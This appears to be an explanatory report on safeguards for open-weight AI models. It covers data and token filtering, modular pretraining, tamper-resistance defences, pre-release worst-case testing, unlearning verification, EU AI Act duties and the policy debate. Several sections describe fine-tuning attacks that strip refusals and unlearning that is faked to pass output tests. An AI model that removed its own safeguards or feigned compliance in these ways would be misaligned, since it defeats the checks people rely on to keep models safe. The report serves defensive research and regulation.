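The parts an app adds to a model, such as filters and document retrieval, can make the app safer or more dangerous than the model alone. If an analyst finds that the model recommends reckless investments, a filter may stop most of those answers from reaching customers. An app built on a model she found no fault with may still give bad advice because it retrieves a misleading document. Safety tests of the app don't apply to the downloaded model either. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs the weights can easily leave out external filters.

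A finding about a service can also become outdated as soon as the provider changes the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Results from tests of that update then no longer applied to the model customers were using.

To trace one bad answer to its cause, an analyst would need the provider's record of that request. The record would have to include the full prompt with any retrieved text, the exact model that answered, and any steering or filtering the system applied.

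## Safeguards when outsiders hold the weights

A developer that runs its own model can check every request and reply, block the ones it considers dangerous, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly send dangerous requests. When someone runs a downloaded copy on other hardware without the developer's filters, the developer can do none of this, because the requests don't pass through its servers.

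The developer also cannot recall the weights after release. OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it cannot replace the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues reported that the model had over 3 million downloads a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests halting downloads and publishing a safer successor, which can slow the spread of a dangerous model. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

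Any lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak safeguard because it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues point out that further training on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make a safeguard take a lot of training and data to undo.

### Filtering the training data

One safeguard is to filter dangerous text out of the training data, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, and a small classifier could then clear the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed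 everything flagged, about 8–9% of documents. Running both steps took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, where models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

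The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted relearning the subject for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after their original training. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

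Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Those 34 chip-hours would cost $93 at the H100 transaction price of $2.74 per hour, and somewhat more for H200s. The experiment shows that filtering survives a cheap attack, but it provides little evidence about a well-funded one. Collecting suitable text may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than paying for chips, though Casper and colleagues consider this unclear.

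Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence held when the model was both trained further and given the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can find such a text may not need the model's help.

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a few hazardous sentences in an otherwise harmless document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. To find medical tokens, they picked 600 medical latents from a Gemma Scope SAE and marked the words that strongly activated at least two of them,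 along with some neighbouring words. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, and filtered the full dataset with it.

With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and token filtering made this easier.

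Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different models and subjects and compared filtering with different defences, so neither figure is a general measure of how well filtering works.

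A mild filter on training data may achieve nothing, because the model can still learn plenty from the text that remains. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) expected this to lower the model's biology scores relative to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model without the same reduction, but the two performed about equally.

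### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, so a developer that also wants a version for trusted virologists has to train a second model. Filters also flag many harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

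Modular pretraining addresses both problems by collecting the knowledge in parts that the developer can delete. It grew out of a method introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The version by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a team mainly from the company AE Studio and Anthropic, is called GRAM. It adds several small networks, or modules, to the feed-forward part of each layer, one for each sensitive subject:

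$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the main network, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if off. When the model trains on a virology text, the main network and the virology module process it together. The module always learns from the text, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge of virology builds up in the module. On general text, the software sometimes turns on a random module, so that the main network learns to work with or without it.

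Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to delete the virology module rather than just set its switch to 0, because anyone with the file could set it back to 1. When the team turned the module back on this way, the model's performance on virology returned to normal.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model that has completed 60% of its training. In a small test on children's stories, a GRAM model with 26 million parameters averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.94 on general text. On one deleted topic it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on filtered data.

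The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering: its ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised, even unlabelled text on its subject mostly changes that module.

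A ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, though part of it reflects general language skill, which helps a model predict text on any subject. The ratio fell as the team scaled the method up to 5 billion parameters. To test whether the removal lasts, the team retrained each model on only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues describe the test as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery under a stronger one. They also don't know whether chat training would weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

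Shilov and colleagues put an earlier method related to GRAM through a harder test. They used it to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, the same amount as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

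### Training for tamper resistance

Some developers try to protect a model that already has the knowledge. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make them less effective. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, some with such defences and some without, against nine kinds of modification. They scored how fully each modified model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each pairing of model and modification, they tried many settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

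All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it also made the model much less capable, even before an attack. Two other defences reduced the capabilities of Llama models even more, and those models still answered most harmful requests after an attack. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were as easy to modify as smaller ones.

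The defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher. Another defence reduced the harm caused by retraining on innocent data from 0.35 to 0.26. These defences may therefore help a company that weakens its model's safeguards by accident, but there is little evidence that they stop anyone from removing the safeguards deliberately.

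| Defence | Largest model tested | Retraining withstood | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | About 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | None observed |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much text as RMU | Slight loss in biology; none noticeable elsewhere |
| Modular pretraining, earlier method (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Full recovery after 92 million tokens | General training 6% slower |
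| Modular pretraining, GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens, the only amount reported | Small |
| TAR (Hossain and colleagues) | 8 billion | Failed at full strength; several hundred steps is the best outsiders have found for any such method | MMLU-Pro score of 0.18 instead of 0.45 |

The last retraining estimate comes from Casper and colleagues, who found that developers of these defences often claim resistance to retraining on thousands of examples or more. Every model in the table is much smaller than Kimi K3.

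### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer needs to know what its model could do if its safeguards failed. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity.

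They compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, High means that a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

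OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But the worst-case estimate depends on the attack used to produce it, and someone may later find a better way to train the same weights. Comparing each release with existing open models could also miss the large combined effect of many small additions, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

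Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test like OpenAI's before release. Hossain and colleagues have published their testing software, so other developers could at least run a standard set of attacks. The software mainly measures whether a model will answer harmful requests, while OpenAI also tried to increase what the model could do, so the software would not replace OpenAI's approach.

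### What else is in the toolkit

The UK AI Security Institute divides the available techniques into those built into the model, software shipped with it, and procedures for the developer. Its safeguards team rated them using its best guesses and singled out two as among the most important: curating the training data, which lowers the risk, and full-access audits, which measure the remaining risk by letting auditors modify the model as an attacker would. The institute took part in *Deep Ignorance*, so its support for data filtering is not independent of that study.

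The institute is much less positive about tamper-resistant fine-tuning, which it says people can undo in minutes with dozens of examples. Filters shipped with a model are even easier to remove, but it still considers them useful against accidents and unskilled attackers, and as components for companies building products. The most certain option on its list is withholding the weights of a high-risk model.

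Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas. The table summarises them, giving only the general aim of the last area.

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and larger datasets; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
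| Tests of modified models | How to build sound benchmarks; which modifications belong in a worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to keep the withheld part of a model secret; how to make such a split fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Provenance | How to identify a model and trace what people have changed |

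Cybersecurity is a hard case for filtering because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it, so removing one may remove the other. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much.

### Checking that knowledge is gone

If a developer claims that its model knows nothing about a dangerous subject, an outsider can't confirm this by asking questions, because wrong answers and refusals don't show whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that fakes unlearning by changing a model's responses without changing its internal state. The attack passed tests based on outputs about 97% of the time. The paper's alternative test, which compares activations before and after unlearning, rejected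 over 99% of the same fakes.

That check needs the original model, which an outsider usually won't have. *RULER* (2026) proposes a measure that needs only the final model. The measure found traces of the removed data after five unlearning methods that had all passed the usual output tests. The experiments covered tables, images, clinical text and faces, so they don't show that the measure would work for weapons knowledge in a large language model.

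Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are active when a language model recognises a name, and others when it does not. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined methods that train a model away from correct answers about particular people or things. These methods weakened the latents for known names but did not strengthen those for unknown ones, which suggests that the model still recognised the names.

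A model can recognise a subject without knowing much about it, however. Linear probes that Rathi and Radford trained on their filtered models could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, even though the filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. The probes on the filtered models struggled, though, to tell neurology from infectious disease. An auditor who found only a general "medicine" direction could therefore wrongly conclude that the filter had failed, and would learn more by looking for finer distinctions.

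Failing to find information with an SAE or a probe is also weak evidence that it is absent, because either tool can miss it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this in a very small network. Training had pushed a signal below the threshold at which it affects the output, and restoring a single number partly exposed it again. The paper does not claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

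For now, the most direct test of whether an ability was removed or only suppressed is to retrain the model and see how quickly the ability returns. Rathi and Radford found that models treated with RMU improved on medical text almost at once, while models trained on filtered data improved gradually. Fast recovery is strong evidence of suppression, but slow recovery can't prove that nothing was left.

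None of this work establishes that a large language model lacks a whole body of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have published models that could be used to test the tools fairly. The models share a design, but some were trained without the hazardous text, while others were trained on it and then had circuit breaking applied. If a tool could reliably distinguish the two groups by their activations, without retraining either, auditors would have a reason to trust it on a model whose training data is secret.

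## Legal duties from developer to deployer

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. A software company fine-tunes it to discuss money, a cloud company hosts the new version, and a bank uses it to answer customers' questions. In the European Union, the AI Act determines what each of them owes regulators, the public and one another.

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model. Most duties concerning the model fall on its provider, normally the company that develops it and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; text reproduced by the trade site PPC Land, 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can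 interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

### The developer

Training the model took 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and classifies it as a model with systemic risk, which is subject to stricter rules. The model in this example falls between the two thresholds.

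A developer can become a provider by uploading a model's files to a public website, even if the developer is based outside the EU and charges nothing. Its duties depend on the model's licence and class.

| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, with an open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
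| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

The Act waives the first three duties because it treats publishing the weights, together with information about the model's design and use, as a form of transparency. The Commission keeps the copyright and training-content duties for open models because the weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

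To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache licence for Qwen3 appear to meet this condition. Kimi K3's licence probably does not, because it requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, and the Commission rejects licences that require separate commercial terms for particular uses. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and don't discriminate. A developer can sell optional support and keep the exemption, but loses it if it offers the model only on its own paid platform.

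These conditions don't include publishing the training data or code. A model can therefore count as open-source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Size can also end the exemption. The Commission gives a common approximation for the training compute $C$ of large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this formula, the developer trained its model on about 7 trillion tokens and would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP at about 24 trillion. Kimi K3 would reach that total at about 16 trillion, counting only the 104 billion parameters it uses for each token. The Commission doesn't offer the formula for mixture-of-experts models, however.

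A developer whose model will exceed that threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can contest the stricter classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards make it safe enough. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the stricter class if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

Some of the duties for systemic risk are hard to apply to open-weight models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor misuse of a model they have released, and emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

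The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, though copies already downloaded would remain.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. More than 30 of the companies that received them had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Open-source developers must also publish this summary, so they can receive the same request. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

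### The company that changes the model

The software company becomes the provider of the fine-tuned model only if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For this model, the threshold is:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 \times 10^{24} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

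The company fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens. It could instead have computed a steering direction by running the model on 200,000 tokens of example text. That takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the software doesn't have to work out how to adjust the weights:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^9 = 4.2 \times 10^{20}, \qquad 2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^5) = 2.8 \times 10^{16}$$

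If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses 10²³ FLOP instead, or 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This may happen fairly often with open models, since the exemption means their developers don't have to supply documentation.

| Change | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold (10²⁴) | Share of the threshold if the original compute is unknown (3.3 × 10²²) |
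|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a steering direction | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.000003% | 0.00008% |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 79 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10²² | 3.3% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 2.4 trillion tokens | 10²⁴ | 100% | 3,000% |

Compute used for steering might not count at all. Under the text published by PPC Land, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts for models without systemic risk, and steering leaves the parameters unchanged.

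Modifications far below the threshold can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts and removed most of its censorship. If each prompt and its answer totalled 5,000 tokens, and the model was trained on each pair once, the retraining would have taken about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, even counting all 671 billion of R1's parameters. This is roughly a fortieth of the lower threshold in the table.

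Cursor's Composer 2, by contrast, probably exceeds the threshold. According to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into its base, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own share would then be three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. This estimate depends on which compute he counted, because the Commission excludes some kinds, such as failed experiments.

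If a company becomes a provider by modifying a model, it has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The test for becoming a provider this way applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines.

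The one-third test still appears to be in force, as the European Commission was still stating it in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the test comes from the guidelines, not the Act. The main changes described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) are later dates for high-risk systems, new bans and stronger enforcement. The Commission's own page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new version.

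It is less clear how strictly the European Commission will apply the test. The guidelines describe it as indicative, and *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats it as a rule of thumb for the broader question of significant change. However, the Commission's FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A modification that used little compute but removed the safeguards of a very capable model might count as a significant change in systemic risk if the test is indicative, but would not if the threshold is strict.

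### Why the Commission measures compute

The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough that regulators and other companies need to know about it. Such a modification probably also uses a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the company making the change should assess its effect on that risk, because the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

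The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute so that it applies equally to large and small models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes ten times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text. With a fixed threshold, companies that modify large models would reach it with much less data than those that modify small ones.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. It calls the test forward-looking, because companies may use more compute for modifications in future, and says its approach may change. It also wants to spare most companies that build on existing models from the full duties of a provider.

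One alternative is to look at what kind of change a company made. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends that developers repeat the relevant safety tests after any material change to the training data, later training methods, design, use of tools or form of release. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, produced the framework jointly with the developer Z.ai. The framework is advice to developers, not a proposal to amend the AI Act, but a regulator could use the same triggers for companies that modify models.

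Another option is to apply the Commission's broader test directly and measure whether a modification has changed the model's capabilities or risk. This would catch more companies that remove safeguards with little compute, but it would be harder to administer. Someone would have to test each derivative and decide how much change is significant, whereas a company can estimate compute before it starts. A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping the compute test and adding a short list of changes that always require new safety tests, such as removing a model's refusals.

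### The host and the limits of licences

Hosting a model doesn't by itself make a company its provider. When a developer uploads a model to a website run by someone else, the Commission treats the developer as the provider. The same reasoning probably applies to a cloud company that runs a model already on the market. Hosts have a larger role in enforcing licences, which can forbid uses that the law allows.

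Suppose the developer's licence bans using its model to deceive customers, and someone uses the fine-tuned version to do so. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes several obstacles to enforcing such a ban. These licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. The paper also cites an argument that the developer can't sue someone who received the model from another licensee, and that the licensee who passed it on has no duty to enforce the terms. It still predicts that companies will comply in most cases, because breaking a licence is a legal risk for them.

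*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) found no case in which a developer had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even after clear evidence of misuse, though it predicted that such cases would come. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose models Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes even though the licence banned such use.

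A restriction can also get lost as people copy and adapt a model. Tse and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, report that derivatives uploaded to hosting platforms don't reliably keep the original model's use restrictions. If the software company leaves the ban off the page for its fine-tuned model, the bank may never learn of it, even though the original terms might still apply.

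Platforms that store model files can remove a model or limit who may download it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models related to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence in a published takedown decision. Removal is not routine, and Hugging Face still lists thousands of models altered to stop them refusing requests.

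A company that runs a model for customers has more control than one that only stores the files. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off access. Tse and colleagues regard such checks, by platforms and downstream companies, as the main controls left after a developer has released the weights.

### The bank

The bank never trained a model, but it has duties of its own under the AI Act as a deployer, because it uses an AI system. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, with or without technical control. If the bank also builds the chatbot and offers it under its own name, it will probably count as the provider of that system too.

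Since August 2026, the provider of a chatbot has had to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. It also has to mark generated content so that software can detect it, though systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. A deployer that publishes deepfakes must label them for human readers and can't rely on the provider's hidden marking. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, deployers have also had to support AI literacy among their staff since February 2025.

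The bank's duties depend more on what it uses the model for than on how the model was trained. For a chatbot that explains savings accounts, the bank has few duties beyond these. If the bank used the same weights to assess people's creditworthiness, the system would be high-risk and face much heavier requirements. Legal 500 reports that the Omnibus postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027.

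The bank may have trouble getting the information it needs to meet its own duties. The open-source exemption frees the developer from having to give documentation to companies that build on its model. The bank can still read the public description of the model's abilities and limits, which the developer must provide to qualify for the exemption. The software company doesn't have to provide model documentation for its fine-tuning, because it stayed below the threshold. The bank should ask for the missing information in its contract.

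A developer outside the EU can state clearly that its model is not for distribution or use in the EU. If the bank builds that model into a system and puts the system into service in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat the bank as the provider of the model itself, with all the duties that follow.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. A national authority would therefore be the first to handle a problem with the bank's chatbot, even if the developer's training caused it. If the bank built the chatbot, it could also complain to the AI Office about a breach by the developer.

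### The United States and China

American state laws on the most advanced models have a much higher threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times the compute in the example. Developers of such models must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

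The California law has no exemption for open weights, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is covered only if it has itself used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach.

Neither law would impose duties on any of the four companies for this model, and many larger open models probably fall outside both laws too. By the same rough formula, Kimi K3 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on about 160 trillion tokens.

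In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, which had included reporting requirements for developers. Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework for developing or releasing open-weight models as of July 2025, only voluntary guidelines. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, does test such models. It assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and worked with Britain's AISI on the assessment of Kimi K3. When a Chinese model's weights are downloadable, CAISI can test it without the developer's cooperation.

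These tests inform policy but don't impose duties on the developer or on American companies that use the model. The government also encourages domestic releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes open-weight models. Hedlin also urges agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models when they buy AI.

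China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. TC260, a national standards committee, has since made recommendations specifically for open models. Tse and colleagues report that under these recommendations, developers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses.

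### Evidence from inside the model

None of these rules requires a deployer to provide evidence about a model's activations. The bank has to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't have to show what the model represents internally or whether fine-tuning changed those representations.

The EU asks more of developers, but mostly for other kinds of evidence. Their technical documentation covers the model's design, training, data, computing resources and energy use. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them with "state-of-the-art tools" and run adversarial tests. They could use sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders for this, but the Commission's guidance doesn't require any particular method. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, and it could download an open-weight model to study its activations.

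Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, and whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final output. The bank would then learn more about the model it uses, though more about its reasoning than its activations. It still wouldn't learn whether its host steers the model, which the one-third test doesn't require the host to document.

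## The dispute over releasing weights and giving outsiders access

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on publishing the weights of a capable model. In 2024 the NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, advised against restricting open weights yet and recommended monitoring their risks. The question came up again in July 2026, after reports that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla, but by then much of the industry had taken a public position on when developers should release weights.

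### The case for release

Supporters of releasing weights made their case in NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Willison counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined late, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

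The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. On safety, they say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many teams can examine an open model and correct its weaknesses. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

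Many signatories would gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. A bigger weakness in the signatories' case is that they support their safety claims mainly by comparing AI models to open-source software, and cite no example of outside inspection making a model safer.

Ai2 argues more specifically that developers should also publish training data, code and checkpoints, so that researchers can check their claims instead of trusting them. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, for example, used OLMo models to study demographic bias in medical applications. Another team, including scientists from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, used OLMo and a search engine for large text collections to investigate how models reason about drug names. Ai2 warns that without such releases fewer research teams could contribute, because universities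 and small laboratories can't reproduce the models from scratch.

Mozilla cares most about ownership. Its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. He also describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. He writes that none of these people asked permission or could have rented what they built.

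These benefits are real, but the dispute is about the most capable models. A cassava model on a phone poses no obvious danger, and hardly anyone wants to restrict it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July and agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

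### Deciding by test results

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He said it also wouldn't address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, because such a government could train a model in secret and never release it. He proposed countering that threat with stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

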